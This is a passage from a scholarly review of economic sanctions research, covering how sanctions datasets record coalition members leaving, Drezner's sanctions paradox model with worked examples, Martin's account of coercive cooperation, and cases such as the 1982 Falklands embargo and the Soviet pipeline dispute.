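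The TIES average also omits every case without a known end, including some very long ones, which makes sanctions look shorter than they are. These cases are called censored because the data stop while the episode is still running, so its full length is unknown. For such cases, TIES now gives the last date on which the researchers found the dispute still going on. Statisticians can then keep the case and treat it as having lasted at least until that date.

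Most sanctions in TIES are short. About half of the cases with a known end finished within a year and three-quarters within 2.7 years, while only 41 lasted longer than about nine years. A study that samples mainly famous embargoes will draw heavily on those 41 and on the cases that never ended.

Even within one dataset, the cases included can change between releases. The first release of the GSDB had 729 cases up to 2016. Yalcin and colleagues report that, for the second release, the compilers found 306 more cases from before 2016, an increase of 42 percent for nearly the same period. For the third, Syropoulos and colleagues merged cases that had the same sender, target and starting year, which reduced 196 entries to 53. These changes alone could shift an estimate of how long sanctions last, so a study needs to state which release it used.

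### Whether the data can show a member leaving

The way the datasets record participation is a more serious problem for research on coalitions than any of these differences. Hufbauer and colleagues score the extent of international cooperation "in imposing sanctions" from 1 for none to 4 for significant cooperation. Each observation gets a single score for its whole duration. The wording suggests that the score measures how much support the sender had when the sanctions began, and therefore initial commitment rather than coalition cohesion.

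A coder might have lowered the score for a coalition that later fell apart, but the score would then mix the coalition's starting strength with its later decline, and it would not show who left or when. The other HSE variables on participation also lack dates. One records whether an international organisation supported the sanctions, and another whether the target received outside help. Studies can use these variables to test whether broad coalitions succeed more often, but not to measure how quickly coalitions shrink.

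In the first section's invented ban on machine tools, four of the eight senders dropped the ban in the third year and the rest in the tenth. HSE would record one cooperation score and one length for the ban. TIES would record one start date and one end date, and it would omit at least three of the eight senders because Morgan and colleagues list no more than five per case. Both datasets could therefore present a coalition that lost half its members as a stable one that lasted about ten years.

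The GSDB could record the departures better, depending on how the states acted. If each of the eight passed its own law and the compilers entered each law as a separate case, the four departures would appear as four dated terminations. The fifth release gives the month of termination where the compilers could identify it, which makes it easier to see who left first. If the compilers entered the ban as one multilateral case, the departures might disappear. The third release introduced a marker for unilateral and multilateral sanctions, but it does not track which states remain in a case.

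The GSDB also has a version by country pair, which shows whether one state had sanctions on another in a given year. For UN sanctions, this version records which states were obliged to take part, rather than which ones did. Felbermayr and colleagues count only 26 UN cases in 2023, but these affected almost 3,000 country pairs because every UN member counts as a sender. A state that never enforced a Security Council resolution is coded the same as one that enforced it strictly. When the Council ends its sanctions, all the pairs drop out at once, which can look like the sudden collapse of a coalition.

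Changes in European Union membership create a further difficulty. Syropoulos and colleagues note that Britain imposed many sanctions of its own because of Brexit. A careless coder could count this as Britain leaving the EU's coalition and starting new sanctions, even where its policy towards the target had hardly changed.

EUSANCT is the best of the five for finding splits between major senders. Its codebook provides for separate start and end dates, sanction types and outcomes for each sender, so the data can show when the United States lifts its sanctions on a country while the European Union keeps its own. But EUSANCT treats the EU as a single sender, so it does not show when a member government stops enforcing a common ban, and it covers only the three main senders.

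In IST, Attia and Grauvogel track the gradual steps by which senders adapt and lift sanctions. A single end date would hide the difference between a sender that drops half of its measures in one year and the rest three years later, and one that drops everything at the end. Their variables, such as expiry dates, reviews and the conditions for lifting, cover what the sender wrote into its rules. These variables can help to date open backsliding by the EU or the United States, but not a failure to enforce rules that remain formally in place.

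Research on coalition decay needs a yearly record of whether each member's sanctions law was still in force and, separately, whether the member enforced it. The country-pair version of the GSDB has roughly the right layout for recording the first, but it codes UN sanctions from the Security Council's decision, not from what each member did. None of the five datasets records each member's enforcement by year.

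## The sanctions paradox and expectations of future conflict

Governments are quicker to sanction adversaries than allies, but they seem to win more concessions from allies. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) attributes both patterns to how often the sender and target expect to be in dispute in future, and Drezner's book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) develops the argument. The theory may also explain why some sanctions stay in force for decades and achieve little, since two adversaries can both prefer deadlock to giving way.

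### Iraq and Israel

Drezner begins with two cases whose outcomes seem reversed. Experts predicted that the 1990 embargo on Iraq would force it out of Kuwait. All the major trading partners cooperated, the senders had clearly signalled that they might use force, and the economic damage was severe. But Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until it lost a war.

A year later the United States pressured Israel without partners. Israel wanted American guarantees for $10 billion in loans. The Bush administration delayed and then refused them, and demanded that Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not agree, and American and Israeli officials believe this cost him the election of June 1992. That August his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms.

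According to Drezner's theory, Israel was willing to concede because it did not expect the United States to exploit the concession later, while Iraq resisted because it did. The two cases illustrate the theory but are a poor test of it, because giving up a conquered country is a much larger concession than halting construction. Israel also conceded only after its voters had changed the government, whereas the theory treats each state as a single decision-maker.

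Drezner found no significant Iraqi concessions in the 1999 book, but later noted in *How not to sanction* that Iraq had discontinued its banned weapons programmes during the 1990s. Saddam Hussein hid this, apparently because he wanted rivals in the region to think he still had the weapons. Fear of future conflict may thus have led Iraq to conceal its compliance, but the opponents it feared included its neighbours, whereas Drezner's model covers only the relationship between sender and target.

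### How the model works

In a deadlock, the sanctions are in force but the target has not given way, and both sides lose trade. A threat of sanctions is credible only if the sender prefers deadlock to backing down.

A sender that expects many more disputes with the target benefits from imposing sanctions even if the target concedes nothing. The target's losses leave it weaker in the next dispute, and carrying out the threat protects the sender's reputation for toughness. These benefits make the sender willing to accept heavy costs. A sender on good terms with the target cares less about either benefit, so it threatens sanctions only when they would cost it little and the target a great deal.

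The same expectations make the target more stubborn. Conceding can shift material advantages to a rival and also teaches the rival that pressure works. A target that expects many more disputes will therefore concede less than a friendly one, even if the sanctions hurt both equally.

Drezner summarises the predictions in a table. The gap in costs is how much more a deadlock would cost the target than the sender.

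| | Few future disputes expected | Many future disputes expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap in costs | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small gap in costs | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

A simplified version, which does not use Drezner's own equations, shows where these predictions come from. Let k be the weight a state puts on its opponent's gains and losses. A state with a k of 1 counts each unit its opponent gains as a unit lost to itself, and each unit its opponent loses as a unit gained.

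- The sender acts if k times the target's cost is greater than the sender's own cost.
- The target concedes at most its own cost divided by (1 + k). Each unit it gives up costs it one unit directly and another k because its opponent now has that unit.

If a deadlock would cost the target 10 units, the results are:

| | Ally (k = 0.25) | Rival (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The sender acts if its own cost is below | 2.5 | 10 |
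| The target concedes at most | 8 | 5 |

This version omits the comfort that a hostile target takes from the sender's losses. Including it lowers the largest concession to (target's cost − k × sender's cost) ÷ (1 + k). If the sender's cost is 2, an ally concedes up to 7.6 units and a rival up to 4. If the sender's cost is 8, the sender does not sanction an ally but still sanctions a rival, which concedes at most 1 unit. These results match the four cells of Drezner's table.

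In both versions of Drezner's model, if the demand could be divided, the target would offer its largest acceptable concession as soon as it was threatened, and sanctions would never begin. In the refined version, sanctions begin when the two sides expect many disputes and the demand is all or nothing. Suppose the sender wants something worth 6 units that cannot be divided. An ally would concede up to 8 in the simpler version, so it gives way to the threat. A rival would concede only 5, so it holds out and the sender imposes sanctions. Neither side then has a reason to change its position. In this model, long duration reflects a stable deadlock and does not indicate that the target is close to giving in.

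Drezner's model has one sender, but applying its arithmetic to a coalition suggests which members might leave first. Suppose two members each impose a ban that costs the target 10 units and the member itself 4. Multiplying the target's loss by each member's k gives 10 for a member with a k of 1, which keeps its ban, and 2.5 for a member with a k of 0.25, which drops out because 2.5 is less than 4. Two governments that object equally to what the target has done may therefore act differently if only one of them expects conflict with it later. This extends the model and is not one of its tested results, and Drezner later treated backsliding as a problem of enforcement.

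The model also implies that a primary sender will struggle to punish its allies for trading with the target. Drezner observes that foreign firms have often complied with American secondary sanctions because they valued the American market more than the target's, but their governments tend to see such sanctions as violating their sovereignty. The United States then faces a costly trade dispute with an ally, and the model predicts that it will back down. The Clinton administration did so when it agreed with the European Union not to implement the Helms–Burton Act, which penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba.

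### Drezner's tests

Drezner first tested the model with regressions on the HSE data and reports strong support for its predictions about when senders threaten sanctions and how much targets concede. Two other explanations did less well. If sanctions worked mainly as a signal that force would follow, targets should have conceded more when sanctions were costly to the sender, but the sender's costs did not explain the variation in concessions. Domestic politics did not explain when senders acted, although it explained the outcome somewhat better.

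The book also includes regressions on how long sanctions last. These are directly relevant to the theory's account of deadlock, but a link between rivalry and length could have more than one explanation. Rivals may quarrel over bigger issues, which take longer to settle regardless of what either side expects in future.

The measure of conflict expectations is another weakness. No dataset records what governments expected, so Drezner mostly inferred it from whether the two states were allies or adversaries. That works for formal allies and long-standing rivals. For other pairs, as Drezner admits, a researcher could be tempted to choose the label after seeing the outcome. Most of the HSE cases also date from the Cold War, when alliances may have mattered in unusual ways.

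The break-up of the Soviet Union allowed a cleaner comparison, because Russia made the same formal demands of fourteen new neighbours that had all belonged to the same state. Drezner found that Russia coerced its adversaries among them more often, and at greater cost to itself, but that its allies conceded far more. States made significant concessions in every case where they neither expected conflict with Russia nor faced a military threat from it, and in no other case.

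There are only fourteen states, so judging one country differently could break the perfect pattern. Governments that already wanted closer ties with Russia may also have conceded more because they had less to lose by meeting Russia's demands. Expectations of conflict would then be only part of the explanation.

Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, repeated the exercise for the 2000s. Russia still used sanctions extensively against these countries, but with considerably less success. The model still helped explain some of the outcomes, but its predictions were less accurate than before. Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's successes in the 1990s had led many of its neighbours to find other trading partners and energy suppliers. Winning a concession in one dispute can in this way reduce a sender's leverage in the next, an effect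 that a model of a single dispute does not capture.

Drezner's last comparison concerns nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up its attempt to develop them, and in the early 1990s it pressed North Korea to do the same. Drezner judges that refusing would have cost the two countries about the same. South Korea gave way to the threat of sanctions, but North Korea made only limited concessions until the United States also offered economic benefits in the negotiations that led to the Agreed Framework.

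The difference fits the model, but another plausible explanation is that South Korea had the United States as an ally to help defend it, so it gave up less security by doing without a bomb. It is also hard to judge motives from the surviving evidence, because many American records were classified and the North Korean government was highly secretive.

The two disputes also differed in visibility. Washington kept its pressure on South Korea secret until it was over, but debated sanctions on North Korea in public. Similarly, Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television, while Moscow said much less about its more effective pressure on Belarus and Central Asia. If this pattern is general, lists of well-known sanctions contain too many disputes between adversaries and make sanctions look less effective than they are.

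### Selection at the threat stage

Targets that are willing to concede have good reason to do so when sanctions are first threatened, so imposed sanctions fall mostly on those determined to resist. Game theorists disagree about why any disputes reach the point of sanctions. Some blame poor information about the other side's resolve, while Drezner stresses indivisible demands and promises that neither side can trust. But their models all imply that threats should succeed more often than imposed sanctions.

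Drezner (2003) looked for evidence of this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. The 116 HSE cases were little help because only five had ended with a threat, although four of those were complete successes. Threats over security often stay secret, since the target does not want people to see it yield and the sender may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner instead studied 195 episodes in which the United States used or threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American officials issue these threats through formal procedures, which makes them much easier to find.

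| Issue | Threat only: cases | Threat only: success | Imposed: cases | Imposed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

An episode counted as a success only if the target changed its policy and carried out the change. Threats did better than imposed sanctions on all three issues, although the difference for trade narrowly missed statistical significance at the 10 percent level. In many of the environmental cases where the United States imposed sanctions, the target gave way within a few days, once it realised that the threat was not a bluff.

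These results are hard to reconcile with the view that governments use sanctions only to satisfy voters or express disapproval, because a threat that never leads to sanctions would do little for either purpose. They do not show that conflict expectations are the cause, since the rival bargaining models predict the same pattern and Drezner did not compare allies with adversaries here. They also do not show that senders who imposed sanctions would have done better to stop at threats, because those senders were probably facing more stubborn targets.

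All 195 episodes concern economic or regulatory disputes, so the gap might be different when security is at stake. The Russian cases provide a little evidence on this. Drezner counted 39 uses or threats of sanctions by Russia, of which 59 percent succeeded. The HSE data include only five for the same period, all of them imposed, of which two (40 percent) succeeded.

A larger sample gives a much smaller gap between threats alone and imposed sanctions than Drezner's 25 percentage points. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) analysed 625 threats from TIES. Senders did not go on to impose sanctions in 340 of these cases, and the target gave in partly or fully in 134 of them, or 39 percent. Among the 285 cases with imposed sanctions, the figure was 33 percent. The gap is therefore six percentage points, although the two studies' success rates are not strictly comparable because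 TIES does not require proof that the target carried out its promises.

### Do senders and targets bargain?

Morgan and Kobayashi accept that some targets give in to threats, but doubt that the usual bargaining theories explain why. They tested six predictions from an unpublished 1999 model by Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers. In that model, the sender does not know whether the target is tough, or is weak and would yield once sanctions began. Weak targets sometimes hold out, hoping to pass for tough ones, and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions to discourage this.

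| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats work better if sanctions would cost the sender little | Supported at first, but not after adding other variables |
| Threats work better if the issue matters more to the sender | The opposite |
| Senders impose sanctions more often if these would cost the target little | The opposite |
| Senders impose sanctions more often if the issue matters to the target | No clear relationship |
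| Imposed sanctions work better if they cost the sender more | No support |
| Imposed sanctions work better if the issue matters less to the sender | Weak support in some tests |

The model's third prediction is that a sender should give up when a target holds out even though sanctions would hurt it badly, because such a target is probably tough. In the data, senders were more likely to impose sanctions in these cases. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires. They recommend studying how governments enforce sanctions laws and how businesses adjust to them.

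Some of these failures may come from how Morgan and Kobayashi measured their variables. They treated an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or weapons supplies, but they also coded all three issues as important to the target. Threats over these issues may have failed because the target cared so much, which would not contradict the second prediction. The expected costs are coders' estimates, which may differ from what governments believed at the time. The third result is harder to explain away, because it grew stronger when Morgan and Kobayashi added other variables.

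One of those added variables, the similarity of the two states' alliances, bears more directly on Drezner's theory because it is a rough guide to whether they expect conflict. States with similar alliances threatened each other less often, as Drezner would predict. Yet the sanctions that senders did impose were less likely to succeed against targets whose alliances resembled their own.

Selection could explain this second finding. If friendly targets usually yield to threats, the few that let sanctions begin will be unusually stubborn. But then threats should have worked better between states with similar alliances, and Morgan and Kobayashi found no significant difference. Their results support Drezner's claim about who sanctions whom, but not the claim that allies concede more. They included alliance similarity only as a control, so this evidence is weaker than a test designed to examine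 its effect.

Other research has been more favorable to the bargaining view. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that a 2013 study of the TIES data by Bapat and colleagues found threats of severe costs to be far more effective than milder ones. This supports the simplest part of Drezner's model, in which targets weigh the cost of refusing, but it does not show that they also weigh future disputes.

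### Iran and Russia

Iran is an awkward case for the theory because it made a large concession to an adversary. In 2015 it accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for the removal of sanctions, and Drezner agrees that economic pressure contributed directly to the deal. The Trump administration reimposed American sanctions in 2018. They severely damaged Iran's economy, but Drezner found no observable concessions in return. The 2015 deal shows that adversaries can sometimes reach an agreement, but the American reversal gave Iran, and perhaps other targets, a reason to doubt that a concession would bring lasting relief.

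Russia fits the theory more closely. In *Asking the Wrong Questions About Sanctioning Russia*, Drezner (2024) argued that nobody should have expected sanctions to force Russia out of Ukraine. Great powers expect frequent conflict with the great powers that sanction them, and states almost never give up conquered territory under economic pressure alone.

Western governments threatened severe sanctions for months before the invasion of February 2022, and Russia invaded anyway. Expectations of future conflict were one reason, but Drezner recounts in *Lose-Lose* that Russia had also built up more than $600 billion in reserves, and that mixed messages from France and Germany gave it grounds to doubt that the coalition would hold together. Russia did not foresee that the senders would freeze about $300 billion of those reserves. A target that has underestimated the cost of sanctions may change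 its mind once it feels them, but Russia did not. Its refusal to back down after the freeze is better evidence of how little it was willing to concede than its refusal when sanctions were only threatened.

Russia's pressure on Europe also failed. It repeatedly suspended gas deliveries in 2022, but the European Union continued to help Ukraine. Russia had more success in 2013 with a friendlier government, when Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, rejected an agreement with the EU after Vladimir Putin threatened sanctions and the use of force. Because Putin also threatened force, it is hard to attribute the concession to the threat of sanctions. The concession then set off protests that drove Yanukovych from power, a kind of reversal that a model of two unitary states cannot represent.

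In a September 2025 blog post, which Ricottone summarises in *The Sanctions Paradox in 2025*, Drezner wrote that he did not expect American oil sanctions to bring peace in Ukraine, citing the long and fruitless pressure on Iran and Venezuela. He still favoured keeping the sanctions on Russia, arguing that they uphold the norm against conquest and reduce Russia's capacity to wage war. In October the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, which produce nearly half of Russia's crude oil exports. According to The Cipher Brief's *Do Oil Sanctions Still Work*, Putin replied that Russia "won't bend".

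The reasons for keeping sanctions on Russia do not depend on Russian concessions, so they fall outside the 1999 model. In a later talk, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, Drezner (2026) said that governments use sanctions so often despite their limited success because they prefer them to the alternatives, use them for purposes other than coercion, and have seen the technology of sanctions improve. A government might sanction a rival for any of these reasons, and keep the sanctions in place for years, without giving much thought to future disputes.

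## How a leading state recruits others

Drezner's model has one sender and one target, but a sender often has to bargain with friendly states before it can put much pressure on an opponent. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin argues that multilateral sanctions are often coercive in two ways, because one state has to persuade, threaten or pay others to join before the coalition can coerce the target.

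### Coincidence, co-adjustment and coercion

Martin describes this bargaining with simple games in which two potential senders each decide whether to impose sanctions. Walentek, in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, summarises the situations they cover:

- In coincidence, both states want sanctions anyway, perhaps because they are ideological allies or because the target is weak. Nobody needs persuading.
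- In co-adjustment, each state would rather leave the work to the other, but both prefer joint sanctions to none. This is the prisoners' dilemma of the first section, and Martin expects institutions to help states out of it.
- In coercion, a powerful state wants sanctions and forces a reluctant partner to join.

The coercion game needs different payoffs from the prisoners' dilemma. These figures are invented:

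| | Partner joins | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Primary sender sanctions | Sender 6, partner 1 | Sender 2, partner 3 |
| Primary sender does not | Sender 3, partner −2 | Sender 0, partner 0 |

Whatever the other does, the primary sender does better by imposing sanctions and the partner does better by staying out, so the result is unilateral sanctions. The primary sender could threaten to drop its sanctions unless the partner joins. A partner that believed this would join, because its payoff is 1 from joint sanctions and 0 from no sanctions. But the partner can see that the primary sender would impose sanctions anyway, because the primary sender's payoff is 2 from acting alone and 0 from no sanctions.

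The primary sender therefore has to bring in another issue, such as trade or aid, which Martin calls tactical issue-linkage. Suppose the primary sender threatens a trade penalty that would lower the partner's payoff by 3 units and the primary sender's by 1. If the partner expects the penalty, it will join, because it would get 1 for joining and 0 for refusing. Alternatively, the primary sender could offer 3 units of aid, so that the partner would get 4 for joining and 3 for staying out.

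### The price of backing out

Neither the primary sender's threat nor its promise of aid is credible yet. The primary sender only loses by carrying out the threat after the partner has refused, and it gains by withholding the promised aid if the partner has joined and cannot easily leave again.

Martin's solution relies on audience costs, a concept that James Fearon had developed in work on deterrence. An audience cost is what a government loses, in support at home or standing abroad, if it commits itself publicly and then backs out. The primary sender's results with and without an audience cost of 4 units are:

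| | Keeps its word | Backs out, no audience cost | Backs out, audience cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, after the partner refuses | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Promise, after the partner joins | 3 | 6 | 2 |

With the audience cost, the primary sender does better by carrying out both its threat and its promise. The partner expects this and joins. In this example, the threat is credible once the audience cost exceeds 1 unit, but the promise requires more than 3 because paying the partner costs the sender more than punishing it.

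If the threat is credible, the primary sender never has to carry it out. Martin notes, however, that in most models where the two sides are unsure of each other's payoffs, some threats are carried out.

Martin argues that a primary sender can raise its audience costs by adopting sanctions that are expensive for itself, since a government that has made its own exporters give up a market will find it embarrassing to let foreign competitors take the business. It can also raise them by working through an international institution, where breaking a commitment may harm its dealings with the same governments on other matters.

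### The 99 cases

Martin tested the argument on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, using the HSE data but not its disputed success scores. Martin used one statistical model to explain the level of cooperation on a four-step scale and another to explain the number of countries that cooperated. The main explanatory variables were the cost of the primary sender's strategy and whether an institution was involved.

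Cooperation was higher when the primary sender adopted costly measures, and also when an institution took part. The results suggest that dominant powers attracted less cooperation as leaders than smaller states did, which would count against the theory that cooperation depends mainly on a dominant power.

The direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. Martin used the model to predict how many countries would cooperate under different combinations of cost and institutional involvement. The 95 percent range around every prediction included the possibility of only one country cooperating, so Martin treats the predictions only as illustrations.

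The ranges are wide partly because of what Martin calls contagion, in which each state that joins makes others more likely to join. Contagion can turn a small initial difference into a large difference in coalition size. It also works against the incentives in the first section's table, where the reward for staying out was largest when everyone else had joined. But the same statistical pattern can appear without states influencing each other, because some causes are more popular than others.

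It is unclear whether costly sanctions attract partners. A serious offence could lead the primary sender to accept high costs and other states to join, even if neither decision affected the other. Martin did not measure audience costs directly but assumed that a more expensive strategy would raise them.

Drezner found no significant link between the primary sender's costs and the level of cooperation in 115 HSE cases. He measured cost as a share of the sender's national income, whereas Martin's measure was meant to capture the sender's chosen strategy. Both results can be right, but the disagreement means that the link between cost and cooperation depends on how researchers measure cost.

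### The Falklands and the Soviet pipeline

Two of Martin's case studies cover events in 1982 that turned out very differently. In April that year Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Britain wanted the other nine members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, to ban imports from Argentina. Margaret Thatcher personally asked the Irish leader for help on 6 April, according to History Ireland's *When C.J. Haughey 'Drove Maggie Mad'*. Ten days later the Community's ban took effect for an initial month. A British minister told Parliament that it affected about a quarter of Argentina's exports (Hansard, 1982).

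As the fighting grew worse, some members began to doubt the ban. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) set out their positions in a secret brief, *European Political Cooperation* (1982), three days before the ban was due to expire. Ireland had publicly called for the withdrawal of the ban. Italy's government was under pressure from business, from the Socialists and from the many Argentines of Italian origin. Greece would support renewal if the others did. The FCO warned that a sizeable group of opponents could have a "domino effect" on members that would otherwise go along with renewal, the reverse of the contagion in Martin's model, where support for sanctions spreads.

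The brief also reported growing evidence that other members were informally linking their support over the Falklands to farm prices and the Community budget. Britain was blocking a rise in farm prices until the others agreed to reduce its budget contribution. Ireland and Italy together did not have enough votes to stop a majority from renewing the ban, but Britain could hardly press for a majority vote while using a national veto on farm prices. The brief advised leaving others to suggest one.

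Foreign ministers met on 17 May and argued for three and a half hours. The FCO's telegram *Falklands* (1982) records that they extended the ban for seven days and allowed Ireland and Italy to stop applying it. Both countries promised to do everything possible to keep Argentine goods out. Denmark supported the ban but thought the Community's trade powers were the wrong legal basis, so it prepared a national ban. The Dutch minister called the arrangement "a monstrosity", but the participating members soon renewed the sanctions indefinitely. In *Solidarity, sanctions and misunderstanding* (2020), Ludlow observes that the embargo was still working when the war ended.

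The sequence of events is consistent with a side payment. On 18 May the Community's agriculture ministers overrode Britain's veto and adopted the farm prices, although Denmark and Greece also objected. A week later Britain accepted a refund of £480 million for one year, with talks on a lasting settlement postponed. The Conservative Research Department's *The European Community* (1982), a briefing note from the governing party, denied that any member had linked its solidarity to the Community's internal disputes. The secret brief is better evidence of what British diplomats believed, since it was not written to defend the government. Even so, the timing does not prove that Britain accepted less money to save the sanctions.

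The United States had more economic power than Britain but less success with its allies. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration restricted sales of equipment for a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to European companies that used American technology. Drezner writes that the administration threatened a trade war to make its NATO allies cooperate. The allied governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

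The threat may have lacked credibility. American firms lobbied Congress to relax the sanctions, and some members introduced bills to end them. Martin infers that Congress would not have supported a trade war. Reagan had also ended the grain embargo the year before, so the United States was asking Europeans to give up valuable contracts while American farmers sold grain to the Soviet Union.

The contrast supports Martin's argument, but credibility was not the only difference. Argentina had seized another member's territory, and a temporary ban on its goods was fairly cheap for most of the Community. The pipeline mattered much more to Western Europe, which wanted the gas and the construction work. The Falklands case also shows that costly commitment can drive partners away. Britain showed strong resolve by going to war, but the bloodshed was one of the main reasons Ireland and Italy stopped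 applying the ban.

### Do institutions create support or record it?

Britain also found partners outside the Community. Hansard records that Canada banned Argentine imports on 12 April and New Zealand on 13 April, before the Community's ban took effect, and Norway followed on 19 April. Institutions may mostly endorse sanctions that states already support, in which case endorsement and cooperation would be correlated even if endorsement had no effect on cooperation.

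Mansfield's *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995) reviews Martin's book together with one on COCOM, the Western group that controlled exports to communist countries. Mansfield accepts that institutions can do much to promote cooperation, but argues that their effect probably depends on members' domestic politics, the type of institution, the strategy and the distribution of power among members. Mansfield also warns that member states or interest groups may capture an institution. If a powerful member controls it, the institution's endorsement may add little to the pressure that member could apply anyway.

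To answer the objection, researchers would need to compare sanctions that were equally popular before an institution considered them. They could study proposals that narrowly passed or narrowly failed, or check whether states joined before or after the endorsement. The HSE cooperation score cannot show the order of events because it is a single figure for a whole episode.

The Falklands records offer some evidence that the Community had an effect. Italy applied the ban for a month despite strong opposition at home. Greece was ready to renew it, although it complained that Britain had not done the same when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. The Community's rules also made joining easier, because one regulation took effect in every member at once. National bans would have required each parliament to pass its own legislation, which the FCO thought impossible in practice.

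In *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions* (2023), Jeong used 1,038 episodes from 1951 to 2005 to study when senders seek an institution's support. Senders tended to seek it when one of their rivals was allied with the target and so might help it evade the sanctions. This counts against the idea that senders go to institutions only when everyone already agrees. But Jeong also found that senders' success in winning support depended partly on their material power, which fits Mansfield's concern about powerful members.

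Drezner similarly found that cooperation and institutional support were both more common when a third country helped the target. Senders may have sought wider backing because of this help, but a target facing a broad coalition also has more reason to ask its friends for help.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

A government can become credible through its record as well as by imposing costly sanctions. Walentek models joint sanctions as a repeated prisoners' dilemma between two states. Each state gains b from the other's sanctions, and its own sanctions cost it c. After each round, the states meet again with probability w, and each stops cooperating if the other does.

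Lasting cooperation is worth (b − c) ÷ (1 − w) to each state, where b is the benefit of the other state's cooperation, c is the cost of cooperating, and w is the chance that the two meet again. A state that defects gets b once and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if w is at least c ÷ b. If the benefit is 4 and the cost is 3, the states need at least a 75 percent chance of meeting again. The same threshold applies when cooperation depends on reputation, but w is then the chance of knowing how a possible partner treated other states in the past.

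In the TIES data, Walentek finds that primary senders were more likely to have partners if they had a record of commitment to sanctions, or had spent more years in the organisation coordinating them. The evidence for years of membership is weaker, and they seem to matter mainly for senders with a poor record. Having many willing allies could also partly explain a sender's good record, because allies make it easier to keep sanctions in place. Walentek's results favoured the view that leaders seek partners to make sanctions more effective, rather than mainly to please voters at home.

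A primary sender may also decide that a partner is not worth recruiting. *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (Wei 2023) models a sender that weighs the pressure a partner would add against the difficulty of agreeing on a policy with it. In Wei's statistical tests, senders were less willing to form coalitions with states whose foreign policy preferences differed more from their own, and more willing when the partner could add more pressure. In some of the many episodes without any cooperation, therefore, the primary sender may never have seriously asked for it.

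Senders can also make joining cheaper by exempting the trade a partner most wants to keep. Wei notes that the 2022 sanctions on Russia at first left out Belgium's diamond imports, France's uranium imports and Italy's luxury goods exports. Such exemptions can enlarge a coalition while reducing the pressure each member puts on the target. Germany initially rejected an embargo on Russian oil but dropped its opposition a month later.

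## Why coalitions lose members, and what international institutions change

Drezner reviewed the statistical research in 2000 and found no test in which cooperation among senders had a significant positive correlation with success. At least four studies concluded that the successful episodes had the least cooperation. One would instead expect coalitions to win more concessions than states acting alone, because a primary sender spends money and diplomatic effort to recruit partners.

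Drezner doubted that faulty scores explained this, because the episodes Hufbauer and colleagues scored as more cooperative did affect a larger share of the target's trade. He looked instead for ways cooperation could fail to help.

### Hard disputes, rigid demands and weak enforcement

Senders may look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, such as those between rivals that expect further conflict. They do so to raise the target's costs, but the target still refuses to concede. Drezner's example is the American attempt to stop Iran from supporting terrorism and acquiring weapons of mass destruction. On this account, a large coalition is a sign of a difficult dispute and does not itself make sanctions less effective.

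Agreement among the senders could also make a settlement with the target impossible. Governments with different interests can often unite around a principle, but a principle is hard to compromise on. The coalition against Iraq in 1990 united around Kuwait's sovereignty. Late that year Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two strategic islands. The coalition had to reject the offer, whatever its merits, because accepting would have violated the principle its members had agreed on.

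Senders may agree on sanctions and then fail to keep them up. Drezner separates evasion by private firms from backsliding by governments because the remedies differ. Inspectors and fines can make smuggling more expensive, but they cannot end it. A government thinking of leaving has to be persuaded that the others will stay.

Evasion can lead to backsliding. Smuggling strengthens people who operate outside the state's control, so a government that cannot stop the illegal trade comes under pressure to legalise it. Exporters who have lost business can also ally with other firms that dislike trade restrictions and with politicians who oppose working with the primary sender.

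Each explanation makes its own predictions:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Senders cooperate in the hardest disputes | More cooperation in territorial disputes, between rivals and in long episodes |
| Shared principles make demands rigid | More institutional support when the sender says the target violated another state's sovereignty, and longer episodes in these disputes |
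| Private firms evade the sanctions | Without institutional support, more cooperation does not raise the target's costs |
| Governments backslide | Without institutional support, coalitions win fewer concessions than single senders |

The first two explanations did badly in Drezner's tests. Cooperation was not significantly more common in territorial disputes or between rivals. Institutions supported claims about sovereignty somewhat more often in a simple comparison, but the difference just missed statistical significance and shrank once Drezner controlled for other factors. The predictions about length also failed. These results weaken both explanations but don't refute them, because nobody can observe how determined two governments are, and a territorial dispute is only a rough sign of their determination.

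Evasion did not seem to be the main problem either. Among episodes without institutional support, sanctions cost the target an average of 1.04 percent of national income when no other state cooperated, 1.00 percent when cooperation was modest, and 3.27 percent when it was significant. A regression that controlled for other factors also linked more cooperation to higher costs.

The people who estimated these costs might have missed hidden trade. If so, their estimates for ad hoc coalitions would overstate the harm and should predict concessions poorly. Drezner found that these estimates predicted concessions at least as well as the estimates for other episodes did, which left backsliding as the most likely explanation.

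### The grain embargo of 1980

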